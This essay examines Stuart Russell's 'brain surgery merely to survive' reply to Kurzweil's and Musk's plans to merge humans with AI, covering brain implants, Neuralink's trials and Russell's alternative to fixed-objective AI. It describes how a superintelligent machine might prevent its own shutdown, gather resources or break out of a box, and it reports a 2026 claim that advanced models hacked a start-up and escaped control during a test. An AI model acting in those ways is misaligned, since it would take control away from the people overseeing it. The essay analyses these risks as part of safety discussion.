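# Stuart Russell's "brain surgery merely to survive" reply to proposals to merge humans with AI

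## Proposals to merge humans with AI before 2019

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) wrote that if "humans need brain surgery merely to survive the threat posed by their own technology", then "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". He was replying to people who hope to keep up with artificial intelligence by merging with it, attaching electronic hardware to the human brain so that person and machine form one extended mind. Just before this reply, he quoted two advocates of the idea, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

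Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook first published in 1995 that Carnegie Council (2020) called hugely influential. *Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Nemani, 2015) also lists him as an adjunct professor of neurological surgery at the University of California, San Francisco, where he worked on computational physiology and the monitoring of intensive-care patients.

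The threat Russell has in mind is superintelligent AI, meaning AI that makes decisions in the real world far better than humans can. Nobody had built it by 2019, and Russell thought it would still take several breakthroughs. He worries about how engineers build machines in general. Under what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine pursues it even if they left out something they care about.

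A weak machine with a flawed objective does limited damage. Russell's example is software that selects items for social media feeds. Its designers set it to maximise clicks, and it can get more of them by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell also blames such software for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, which is a far stronger claim than the example needs. A superintelligent machine with the same sort of flaw would be much harder to correct. It would work out that it cannot achieve its objective if someone switches it off, and it would take steps in advance to prevent that. Having an objective would be reason enough to do this, even if the machine had no wish to stay alive. In a passage that Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible* quotes, Russell adds that such machines will also acquire whatever resources help them. The control problem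 is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

Merging humans with AI looks like a way to avoid the control problem. The idea is that if people become part of the machines, there is no separate AI left to fear.

### What brain–computer interfaces could do

Any merger needs a brain–computer interface, a device that carries signals from the brain to a computer, or from a computer to the brain. Neurons signal electrically, and an electrode close enough to them can detect or trigger those signals. The writer Tim Urban reviewed the state of the art in an April 2017 Wait But Why article, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, which is also Russell's source for Musk's views.

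A paralysed person can move a cursor on a screen by thought. Surgeons place a chip four millimetres square, with 100 needle-shaped electrodes, in the motor cortex, the region of the brain that commands movement. In most paralysed people this region still works, but its commands fail to reach the muscles. Researchers then ask the patient to try to move an arm in different directions, such as right or left. Each neuron tends to fire for one kind of movement, so an attempt to go right might register on 38 of the electrodes and an attempt to go left on 41 others. A computer uses many such attempts to build a table of which pattern goes with which direction. After that, the cursor moves when the patient tries to move the arm.

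Devices can also send signals into the nervous system. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses and passes them to the auditory nerve. Most have about 16 electrodes, which is enough for a deaf person to follow speech, though Urban estimates that the full richness of hearing would take 3,500. Sending signals into the brain is harder than reading them. Philip Sabes, a scientist on Musk's team, told Urban that an electrode meant for a few neurons tends to stimulate many of their neighbours as well.

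These devices are useful but a long way from merger, so before 2019 Kurzweil and Musk could offer only forecasts of it. As of 2017, nobody had carried more than a couple of hundred electrodes in the brain at once, enough to measure roughly 500 neurons. Musk's team told Urban that an interface that could change the world might need to record a million. The number of neurons researchers could record at once had been doubling every 7.4 years, and at that rate they would reach a million around the end of the century. If the number doubled every 18 months, as the number of transistors on a chip once did, they would get there in 2034. By 2019 Musk's company had shown a system that read from a rat through 1,500 electrodes, but it did not put its first device into a person until 2024.

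### Kurzweil's version

Russell quotes an interview that Kurzweil, an inventor who was then a director of engineering at Google, gave at the Exponential Finance conference in New York in June 2015. Kurzweil said that people would merge directly with AI and "become the AIs". He predicted that their thinking would be mostly non-biological by the late 2030s or the 2040s, and that the non-biological part would eventually have enough capacity to simulate the biological part and understand it completely.

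CNNMoney's *Ray Kurzweil* (2015) reported Kurzweil's prediction that in the 2030s nanobots, tiny robots made from strands of DNA, would connect the brain to the cloud, where thousands of computers would add to its intelligence. In a later interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil said he expects the cloud to do much of the thinking because the brain has a limited size, while the cloud keeps expanding. On that assumption, the biological share of a person's thinking shrinks even if the brain loses nothing.

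Miles, in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us 'Godlike'*, asked several scientists whether the nanobots would work. David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the 2030s were too early. Nanobots would need a source of power, and they would have to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies and move through the tiny spaces between brain cells without harming the proteins and sugars there. James Friend, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, was more hopeful and expected effective brain nanobots within two to five years. But he was thinking of uses such as preventing epileptic seizures, and a device that can do that is far from being able to connect a mind to the cloud. Kurzweil could point to his forecasting record: by his own assessment, 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct.

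He looked forward to this. At a discussion at Singularity University, he promised that people with enhanced brains would be funnier, sexier and better at expressing love. As an example, he imagined meeting Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and needing something clever to say. The 300 million modules he attributes to his neocortex would not be enough, so he would call on a billion in the cloud. He also expected people to become more different from one another, since each could go much further into, say, a particular kind of music. He had told the New York audience that transcending limitations is the nature of being human, and on that view merging with AI is the next step.

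### Musk's version

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, came to support merging humans with AI because he was alarmed about AI. In March 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that he had launched a company, Neuralink, to connect brains with computers. Fortune's *Elon Musk's New Startup Wants to Merge Human Brains With Computers* (2017) reported that Neuralink had registered in California as a "medical research" company in July 2016 and that Musk planned to pay for most of it himself. The company aimed to build what he called a neural lace, a term from Iain Banks's science fiction novels for a permanent link between the cortex and computers. The BBC's *Elon Musk creates Neuralink brain electrode firm* noted that Musk had confirmed the launch in a tweet. In a tweet of 28 March, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Neuralink*, he wrote that it was difficult to find the time but that "existential risk is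 too high not to".

*Elon Musk's latest target* (Anderson, 2017) described a plan for implants that would first treat neural disorders and might one day put humanity on a more even footing with superintelligent computers. Musk told Urban that he wanted a product for severe brain injuries on the market in about four years, and that people without disabilities might be using the technology in eight to ten. Fortune's *Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2017) pointed out that he had competitors. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson had invested $100 million in Kernel, a company that aimed to combine human and machine intelligence, and Facebook was also working on an interface.

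It is not obvious why somebody who fears AI should respond by building brain implants. Musk's reasoning, as he gave it to Urban, runs as follows:

1. AI will come to surpass human intelligence by a lot. Musk's evidence was AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five and a year later was beating the best players in the world every time.
2. Nobody is going to stop this. In 2015 Musk had told Urban that people should not build superintelligent AI at all. By 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect.
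3. Two things may then go wrong. A small group may monopolise the power of AI, or the AI may escape human control.
4. An AI that is separate from people and vastly more intelligent may have aims contrary to their interests, and the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on them.
5. The degree of separation depends on how fast people and AI can communicate, and the present link is far too slow.
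6. So people should connect their brains to computers directly, and should manage it before superintelligent AI has got too far ahead.

Musk's argument depends mostly on a claim about speed. He thought people were already cyborgs, with phones and laptops forming a digital layer on top of two layers in the brain, the limbic system, which produces urges such as hunger and fear, and the cortex, which reasons and plans. The connection to the digital layer is slow, especially for output, because a person can use only speech or fingers. Musk thought output had even become slower, since people used to type with ten fingers and now type with two thumbs. He expected a direct link to the brain to be faster by many orders of magnitude. Without one, he argued, people would be too slow for an AI to communicate with, and it would "go by itself".

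With a brain interface, the AI would no longer be something "other". Musk said it would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. Urban explains that a hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and that someone torn between work and idleness feels like a single person who lacks discipline. In the same way, a solution from the AI layer would feel like one's own idea. Urban strongly supports Musk, but he admits that he could hold on to this thought only for moments at a time before the AI went back to seeming like somebody he was talking to.

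Neither of them shows that an AI that feels like part of a person would share that person's aims. A cortex and a limbic system share a body, and both die if it starves. An AI that runs on computers somewhere else has no such stake in the person it is linked to unless its builders give it one, and a faster connection does not create that stake.

Urban raised a different difficulty with Musk, namely that even a perfect interface would leave human thought much slower than a computer's. Musk more or less conceded this. Higher bandwidth would not solve every problem, he said, but it was "directionally correct", and he asked why anyone would go in any other direction. (Russell spends the third part of *Human Compatible* on another direction.)

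Musk said that without merger, humans would fall behind and become useless, or become pets, "like a house cat". He then added that the house cat was a good outcome. He also hoped that merger would prevent monopoly. If everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, billions of people joined to AI would make decisions about the future together, and it would be hard for any one of them to dominate the rest.

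In 2018 Musk made the case again in a television interview. He argued that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, it pushed species such as gorillas and chimpanzees into small habitats or zoos, and he thought that the same might happen to people. Axios' *Elon Musk*, which summarises the interview, gives symbiosis with AI as Neuralink's long-term aspiration. The hardware would be a chip and "a bunch of tiny wires" in the skull. It was perhaps a decade away, and an early use would be repairing spinal injuries.

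Musk wanted to avoid opening skulls. He had talked to Urban about a device inserted through an artery, like a heart stent, and about an automated procedure like laser eye surgery, since neurosurgeons are few and expensive. But the chip he described in 2018 requires an operation on the head. Russell's words about brain surgery therefore fit Neuralink well, but only loosely fit Kurzweil's nanobots, which are supposed to travel through the brain's capillaries.

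Kurzweil and Musk also wanted merger for different reasons. Kurzweil saw it as a benefit, and thought a person who declined it would miss a great deal of wit, love and music. When a questioner at Singularity University asked him about the world after AI outpaces human intelligence, he said that the main strategy against an existential threat "comes from governance and social systems", and he did not mention merger. Musk saw benefits too, and told Urban that two people might share the exact picture of a bouquet without a word, and that an implant might help old people remember their children's names. But he was in a hurry because he thought superintelligent AI was dangerous, so Russell classes his version as primarily a "defensive strategy". Musk's case for merger would lose its main premise if superintelligent AI turned out to pose no threat, while Kurzweil's would be unaffected.

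## The passage in Human Compatible and its argument

The sentence about brain surgery is on page 165 of the Viking hardcover, at the end of a part headed "merge with the machines?" that begins on page 163. This part is in chapter 6, where Russell reviews the reasons people give for not worrying about superintelligent AI. By this point he is discussing easy solutions, and he admits that he looked for one himself once he understood the risk.

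Russell rejects the idea of switching the machine off, because a superintelligent machine would have prepared for that. He is more favourable to sealing it in a box and letting it only answer questions. The machine would still have a reason to break out, since it could then get more computing power and make people ask it easier questions, and nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure even against ordinary humans. But when his research centre asked at a 2018 workshop what people would do if they knew that superintelligent AI was less than ten years away, Russell answered that he would persuade developers to build a question-answering machine instead of one that acts in the world, and meanwhile work on making it safe.

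Russell then turns to teams of humans and machines, which companies like to offer as reassurance about jobs. He replies that a team fails if its members have different objectives, so somebody still has to make the machine's objectives match people's. He next introduces merger as teaming "taken to its extreme".

### Whether people could merge with machines

After quoting Kurzweil and Musk, Russell describes two technical obstacles. The first is attaching a device to brain tissue, supplying it with power and connecting it to the outside world. The second is knowing where in the brain to attach it and what it should compute, when scientists understand almost nothing about how neurons produce higher levels of thought. Russell is "not completely convinced" that either obstacle is insuperable.

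On the first, he points to neural dust, a Berkeley project to build implants small enough to sit directly on a nerve. By 2018 the devices were down to about a cubic millimetre, so he suggests that "neural grit" might be a better name. His endnote cites *StimDust* (Piech, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which presents a nerve stimulator of 1.7 cubic millimetres with no battery and no wires. Stimulators in clinical use took up more than 6,000 cubic millimetres. Surgeons often had to put them some way from the nerve and run a lead to it, and leads can break and cause infections. With StimDust, a hand-held transmitter sends ultrasound through the skin, a crystal in the implant turns it into electricity, and a chip uses the timing of pauses in the sound to set the next pulse. The device worked through about five centimetres of pig tissue.

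This is good evidence that a tiny implant can get enough power, but weaker evidence about brains. Piech and colleagues tested the device in anaesthetised rats on the sciatic nerve, which runs down the leg, and showed that it could make the muscles twitch. The implant could not record from neurons, and it transmitted only whether it was stimulating at that moment. Other engineers have since worked on recording. Popular Science's *This brain implant is smaller than a grain of rice* describes a Cornell University device that measures electrical activity in the brain and transmits it wirelessly.

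To address the second obstacle, Russell points to the brain's ability to adapt. Scientists used to think they would have to work out the brain's code for arm muscles before they could connect it to a robot arm, and understand how the cochlea analyses sound before they could replace it with an implant. Instead, the brain largely learned for itself how to steer the arm and interpret the implant's signals. Russell thinks people might likewise connect the brain to extra memory, a computer or another brain without ever understanding how the brain works.

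That may be too hopeful. Someone learning to use a robot arm can see whether it reached the cup, and someone with a new cochlear implant can ask the speaker to repeat a word, so the brain gets feedback it can use to correct itself. It is much less clear what feedback there would be for a device that supplied conclusions or plans, because a person who could already tell good ones from bad would have less need of the device. But Russell says only that such devices are possible, and his main argument does not depend on their working.

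### Schneider's warning

Russell attaches an endnote, number 27, to his remark about not understanding how any of it works, and the endnote is more worrying than anything in the passage. It cites the philosopher Susan Schneider's book *Artificial You*, which warns that people who adopt such devices may end their own conscious existence without realising it, and that they might also create conscious machines and make them suffer.

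Schneider explains the first danger in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from the book. Nobody knows whether a microchip can be conscious. If it cannot, a person who has the brain parts responsible for consciousness replaced with chips stops being conscious, even if the body behaves as before. Even if chips can be conscious, the patient may not survive, because after enough changes the conscious being that remains may be somebody else.

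Whether a copy in silicon would be the same person depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If people are essentially their brains and bodies, nobody can survive a move to silicon. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern, like the shape that water keeps as it rushes past rocks in a stream, and a pattern could in principle move. Schneider objects with an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who is dying, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The scan works, but Jake is still in his old body and still dying, while the android also believes that it is Jake. Both have his pattern, and they cannot both be him, so having the pattern is not enough to make someone Jake. One could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, but then the android is only a replacement for Jake.

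The story is about copying a mind, which a brain implant doesn't do. Schneider's warning is most serious for devices that replace brain tissue. An electrode that leaves the tissue in place gives much less reason to fear that the patient no longer exists. The warning still matters more to Musk than to most people, because he wants merger in order to survive, and the operation would defeat that purpose if it ended the patient's conscious life. Russell could have built an argument on this, but he left it in an endnote.

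### The turn from feasibility

Russell's next point doesn't depend on the obstacles or the endnote. "Regardless of the technological feasibility of these ideas", he writes, one has to ask whether merger is "the best possible future for humanity". The next sentence, about brain surgery, ends the passage.

Readers can easily miss the change of subject. Blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex condenses the whole passage to "Sounds hard," but Russell has just spent a long paragraph explaining why it might not be all that hard. His complaint would stand even if Neuralink's device worked perfectly.

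Russell's argument also differs from the usual objection to Musk's proposal, that merging would not achieve what he wants. The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots*, for example, questions whether merging would keep people relevant for long, partly because of what the human brain would contribute. Someone could reject that objection and still agree with Russell.

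### What the mistake was

Judging by the rest of the book, the mistake Russell mentions on page 165 is almost certainly the standard model, with its fixed objectives, though he does not say so there. In a section of chapter 1 called "What Went Wrong?", he traces the trouble to the definition of intelligence that AI researchers adopted. They counted a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives, and they supplied those objectives. He opens chapter 2 by comparing this to a dead end, where one should go back to find the wrong turn. In chapter 7 he calls putting values into a machine "exactly the mistake" to avoid, because people are so unlikely to get the values exactly right.

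Russell wants engineers to keep building AI but to build it differently. He does not think the mistake was to build powerful AI at all, and in chapter 1 he says that the march towards superhuman intelligence seems unstoppable, a point on which he and Musk agree. He also does not blame AI companies alone, since economists, statisticians and the designers of autopilots work with fixed objectives too. When he explains in chapter 7 how AI researchers came to accept the standard model without examining it, he corrects "they" to "we".

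In Russell's alternative, the machine's only aim is to bring about what people prefer, but it starts out uncertain what that is and has to learn it from their behavior. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a robot that is asked for paperclips and starts turning its owner's dog into them. The owner shouts and lunges for the off switch. A robot built on the standard model would have reason to fight the owner off. Russell's robot would treat the lunge as evidence that the owner did not want what it was doing, and since it aims only at what the owner wants, it would let itself be switched off. For the same reason, it would ask before doing anything drastic.

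Building such a machine is harder than describing it. The robot has to start with a range of guesses about what people might want. In an example of Russell's that Slate Star Codex retells, it learns that a woman values paperclips at 80 cents, when she actually values them at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. No amount of evidence will correct the robot if its starting guesses left out that possibility. But a robot that considers every possibility can't generalize from what it observes, and learns only what she wanted at a particular time and place, such as in her bedroom at 12:08 one January morning.

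Researchers have since made the idea work in larger settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft without telling it which house the player had in mind. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier experiments. A simulated player working alone made 200 building moves and finished about 71% of the house. With the assistant, the player made 158 moves and the two finished about 80%. If the assistant built the walls too high and a player removed one extra block, the assistant removed the rest. Real players also needed fewer moves with its help. But Laidlaw and colleagues say that companies mostly train assistants to give answers that people rate highly, a method that does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about what its user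 wants.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant estimates how much better it would do a task if it had the answer to a question, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble. In simulated household tasks, with a language model playing the user, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained specially to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when set to reason harder, so it would be unwise to expect Russell's kind of uncertainty to appear by itself as models improve. None of these experiments involved a machine that could resist its user, which is the case Russell cares about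 most.

### The argument in steps

With the standard model filled in as the mistake, the argument looks like this:

1. Superintelligent AI with a fixed objective threatens human survival.
2. The threat comes from the way engineers build the machine. High intelligence alone would not produce it.
3. Engineers can build AI another way, and people would then be safe with the brains they have.
4. It is better to be safe without brain surgery than to need brain surgery in order to be safe.
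5. So if people come to need the surgery, somebody made a mistake earlier.
6. So people should correct the mistake instead of preparing for the surgery.

Only the fifth step is in the sentence on page 165, where Russell qualifies it with "perhaps". The first three come from other chapters. He never states the last step, but readers naturally infer it because he goes on to spend much of the book on the correction. The fifth step is called the diagnosis below, and the last one the advice, because the diagnosis can be right even if the advice is wrong.

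The diagnosis applies to Musk, who wants people to have implants "merely to survive", because he thinks AI will otherwise leave them behind or turn on them. It does not apply to Kurzweil, who would want to merge even with a perfectly safe AI, for the sake of better jokes and more music. Only the preceding sentence applies to him, where Russell in effect asks whether this is the best possible future. Kurzweil would say yes, and Russell gives no reason in the passage to disagree.

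Russell also does not show that merger would fail to protect people. He could have argued this from his remark on page 163 that a team needs shared objectives. If merger is an extreme kind of team, then a person joined to a machine with the wrong objective is in trouble however fast the connection is. The case that merger would protect people was not well developed either. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a forum post, reports that a search turned up no satisfactory account of how such interfaces would help make AI safe, so it puts one together.

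### Seat belts

The remaining objections come from neither Russell nor a published critic of his. The first is that people routinely protect themselves against technology they made, so needing such protection does not by itself show that they made it wrongly. People wear seat belts because they built cars, but few conclude that somebody made a mistake somewhere in the history of the car.

Brain surgery differs from wearing a seat belt in three ways. First, surgery is dangerous in itself, while a seat belt hardly is. That difference could shrink. Piech and colleagues hope that doctors will one day be able to inject devices as small as theirs, and if getting an implant became as easy as getting a vaccination, "brain surgery" would no longer be the right name for it. Second, a driver can take the belt off at the end of the journey, but a person who has come to think partly with an implant may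 lose a good deal by giving it up. Third, merger changes the mind it is supposed to protect, however quick the operation, while a seat belt leaves the driver unchanged. This is why Schneider's question arises for implants and not for belts.

Russell's argument is about proportion. If a new car were so dangerous that passengers needed skull surgery before they could ride in it safely, people would ask the manufacturer to redesign the car. The need for such a drastic protective measure is a sign that something went wrong earlier, provided that a better design was available. If nobody could have designed the danger away, the people who face it may have made no mistake. Russell's diagnosis therefore depends heavily on the claim that engineers can build AI the way he proposes.

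### When the mistake is past undoing

Russell could be right that the standard model was a mistake, and Musk could still be right that people should get the implants ready, if it is too late to change how companies build AI or if nobody can make them change. Similarly, a person who needs a lung operation after smoking for forty years made a mistake somewhere along the line, but advice not to start smoking is no help by then, and the operation may be the best choice left.

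Much depends on timing and odds, as an invented example shows. Suppose safe AI without surgery is worth 100, unsafe AI with surgery 60, and unsafe AI without surgery 0. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to redesign AI succeeds.

If people can prepare only one course, redesign is worth 100*p* and surgery is worth 60, so redesign is better when *p* is above 60%. If they can prepare both, they use the surgery only when the redesign fails, and preparing both is worth 100*p* + 60(1 − *p*).

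| Chance that redesign succeeds | Redesign only | Surgery only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 60 | 72 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | 84 |
| 90% | 90 | 60 | 96 |

Unless the redesign is certain to succeed or certain to fail, it is better to prepare both the redesign and the surgery than either one alone. Car makers, for example, fitted seat belts and also redesigned the cars. This argument counts against the advice to correct the mistake instead of preparing for surgery, but not against the diagnosis that a mistake was made.

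The figures in the table hold only if preparing for surgery takes nothing away from the redesign. If the preparation diverted enough money and talent to cut the redesign's chance of success from 90% to 70%, pursuing both would be worth 88, slightly less than the 90 from redesign alone.

It also makes the more important assumption that the surgery works. If merger protected people only half the time, surgery alone would be worth 30, and redesign would be better if its chance of success were above 30%. And if Russell's point about teams carries over to merger, the surgery protects nobody when the redesign fails, because the connected machine still has the wrong objective. Preparing both would then be worth 100*p*, the same as redesign alone. Musk's implants are useful as insurance only if they can protect people from an unsafe AI.

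## The sentence and the merger proposals from 2020 to 2026

In September 2020, a year after the book came out, Russell was a guest at CYBERSEC, a cybersecurity forum held by the Kosciuszko Institute in Kraków. Anna Zagórna interviewed him during the forum for a Polish website on AI. Musk had recently shown Neuralink's chip to the public, and she asked whether connecting minds to very fast computers would be beneficial or dangerous.

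Russell repeated the book's answer almost word for word, including the sentence about brain surgery. He left out Kurzweil and the technical obstacles and discussed only Musk, who he said wanted "a chance of not losing outright" to superintelligent machines. The sentence about brain surgery fits better here than in the book because it applies to Musk but not to Kurzweil.

No other later use of the sentence has been found. Russell may well have repeated it in the many long interviews he has given since then, but there is no good reason to call it famous. The earlier interview matters more for two arguments against merger that he added to those in the book.

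### Enhancement that nobody can refuse

Zagórna asked what would happen if somebody became superhuman, with knowledge from the network as well as from the brain. Russell replied that this was part of the problem. If neural enhancements work, he said, one should assume that having them "will become obligatory for everyone", because people without them would be second-class persons. He thought the same about genetic enhancement.

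Russell was probably describing practical pressure to get implants, not a legal requirement. No law requires people to own a phone, but life is hard without one where banks and employers assume everybody has one.

An invented example shows how this could happen even if everyone would rather not have an implant. Two equally able people compete for a job worth 100, so each has a 50% chance of getting it and an expected value of 50. The risk and recovery from an implant reduce its owner's expected value by 10. If only one person has an implant, that person's chance rises to 90%. The table shows one candidate's expected value.

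| | Rival has no implant | Rival has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate has no implant | 50 | 10 |
| Candidate has an implant | 80 | 40 |

The candidate is better off with the implant whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both have the operation and end up with 40 each, although they could have had 50 each if neither had the implant.

The result depends on the implant being useful only for beating other people. Suppose it also makes its owner better at everything else, and that this is worth another 20. Then two people with implants get 60 each, and the pressure to get one has left them better off. Reading is also nearly obligatory, and people who cannot read are at a severe disadvantage, but hardly anyone thinks writing was a mistake. Russell's argument therefore also depends on people having good reason to refuse the enhancement, which is plausible for brain surgery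 but less so for a safe device that they could take off at night.

Russell can use this argument, unlike the book's sentence, to reply to Kurzweil, who expects merged people to become more different from one another. If Russell is right, it would become very hard to stay unmerged, which is one way of being different.

Russell's reply is less of an objection to Musk, who already thought that people without AI extensions would end up as something like pets. The two make much the same prediction about people who refuse, but Musk takes it as a reason to build the implants, while it leads Russell to doubt that anyone should want a future in which people need them.

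### Infiltrated brains

Russell made his other argument in reply to a question about privacy. He thought the privacy of thoughts could be partially guaranteed, but that people might find ways to infiltrate brains connected to the internet "and control them". He compared such a connection to joining one's bloodstream to a global pool of blood.

How bad this would be depends on what the device does. An intruder in an implant that only reads from the motor cortex could steal the signals or move the owner's cursor, which is serious if the cursor can send messages and spend money, but could not send signals into the brain. Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would turn a camera's images into electrical pulses and stimulate the visual cortex with them, so that a blind person sees spots of light (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).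 Someone who took over such a device could presumably produce false spots or remove real ones, though that is still far from controlling what a person decides.

Merger would require far more writing to the brain. If the AI's solutions felt like the person's own ideas, as Urban expected, an idea planted by an intruder would too. An intrusion would therefore be harder to notice the more completely merger did what Musk wanted. By contrast, someone who reads a suspicious message on a phone can at least put the phone down and think about it.

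Russell was talking about human intruders, but his argument becomes stronger if the intruder is the AI itself. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). Although the incident had nothing to do with brains, people who connect their brains to a network for protection against AI also give any AI that can break into networks a way into their brains. The passage in *Human Compatible* gave no reason to think that merger would fail to protect people, but this vulnerability is at least the beginning of one.

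An implant could avoid much of the danger by working offline, but then it could not use the cloud, where Kurzweil expects most of the thinking to happen.

### Neuralink's patients

In 2020 no one had yet received a Neuralink implant. Noland Arbaugh became the first on 28 January 2024. He had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident at a lake in 2016, and used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine by the journalist Ashlee Vance, describes how a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The device is about the size of a quarter and sends signals wirelessly to a computer, so he can move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Musk had once hoped to reach the brain through an artery, but Arbaugh's implant required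 brain surgery.

Arbaugh rather liked the idea of becoming a cyborg, and worried mainly about how his mother would take it if something went wrong. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", and connects this with what people in Silicon Valley call the Merge. That is an exaggeration, because by Vance's own description the implant sends Arbaugh's intentions to a computer and doesn't supply him with thoughts.

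Neuralink had 21 recipients by January 2026. The company's own report on them, as summarised by Live in the Future, gives a speed of 40 words a minute for turning thought into text and about 15 minutes for gaining basic control of a cursor. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain had pulled back, and software recovered part of what he lost. Neuralink reported no further cases after surgeons changed the procedure. Seven people had operations in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. The latest count, about 26 people by mid-2026, is less certain because it comes from a vendor's blog, Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*. More than 10,000 people were on the waiting list in December.

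The trials are for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment. Some participants control a robotic arm, and a newer study tries to decode the words that people with impaired speech want to say. Blindsight is further behind. On 3 December 2026 Musk said that the first implantation in a person was imminent, but zhangguanghua points out that Neuralink had neither published human data on it nor registered a trial for restoring vision. American regulators gave Blindsight a "breakthrough" designation in 2024, which speeds up their review but isn't evidence that the device works.

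These are large gains for the patients, but they have taken longer than the four years Musk forecast in 2017, and the implant is still in trials.

They are not evidence that implants protect anyone against AI. Musk argued for merger mostly on grounds of speed, and 40 words a minute is about what a moderately fast typist manages on a keyboard. That is much faster than using a mouth stick, but it offers no improvement to a person with working hands. Musk had expected a direct link to be faster by many orders of magnitude, and just three would mean 40,000 words a minute.

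Greater speed would not show that implants protect people from AI. A trial of protection would have to test, for example, whether people with implants could catch an AI deceiving them when people without implants could not, or could stop it from doing something they did not want. Neuralink's registered trials concern movement and speech, so a patient could do well in all of them and still be no safer from a superintelligent machine than anyone else.

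Neuralink is no longer the only company associated with merger. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to communicate with neurons using ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of implanted wires. Altman had argued in 2017 that merger was probably the best available outcome, because two species that both wanted to dominate would come into conflict. If Merge Labs succeeds, merger may not require brain surgery, and Russell's wording would no longer fit. He could still ask why people should have to alter their minds to be safe from a product.

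### What Musk proposed in 2026

Musk still expects humans and machines to merge, according to Vance's article. But the answers he gave interviewers in 2026 about the dangers of AI make merger look much less like a plan for survival.

In July Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Asked whether humans would still be in control in ten, he said it was unlikely and compared humans to chimpanzees. The transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), shows how far his mood had changed. He could see no way to stop the progress of AI and robots, and thought that even if there were a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. He still put the risk above zero. When Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance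 of blowing up, he answered, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it."

In 2018 Musk had used the fate of the chimpanzees as a warning and offered symbiosis as the way to avoid it. Now he was predicting something like that fate within ten years. The prediction was odd if he believed that implants would arrive in time to keep people in charge, unless by "humans" he meant only people who had not merged with AI.

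Musk's proposed safeguards now applied mostly to the AI itself. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted leading companies to discuss safety every few weeks and to review one another's models before release, rather than have the government review them. In October he discussed the design of AI with the biographer Walter Isaacson in a podcast, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in Chinese as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). Musk said that people could not expect to control a machine vastly more intelligent than themselves. He said its builders should give it a concern for truth and a curiosity about the universe, and that it would then value human civilisation as something interesting. He expected it to treat people somewhat as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling over them.

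Musk used HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to explain why truth matters. HAL has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it satisfies both by killing the crew and delivering the bodies. Musk blames the contradiction between the orders. Russell could use the same story as an example of the standard model, since HAL's orders left out keeping the crew alive. The kind of machine Russell proposes would have reason to ask before killing anyone.

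Russell would probably have the same complaint about curiosity, since it is another objective that people put into the machine and it leaves out most of what they care about. A curious AI might well preserve humanity, but it might also experiment on people if that made them more interesting to it.

### The reply from inevitability

Probably the best reply to Russell, also found in Musk's recent remarks, is that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone thinks of it, because companies and countries are competing to build it and none of them can stop the others. People can only decide how well to prepare. Telling them about an earlier mistake doesn't help them, just as it doesn't help the smoker who already needs a lung operation.

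Musk gave Minton Beddoes an example of this from his own life. He had long declined to take part in AI, then helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic, which he now regards as the leader. He had not meant to speed anything up. "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," he said, and one could be sad about it "or join the club".

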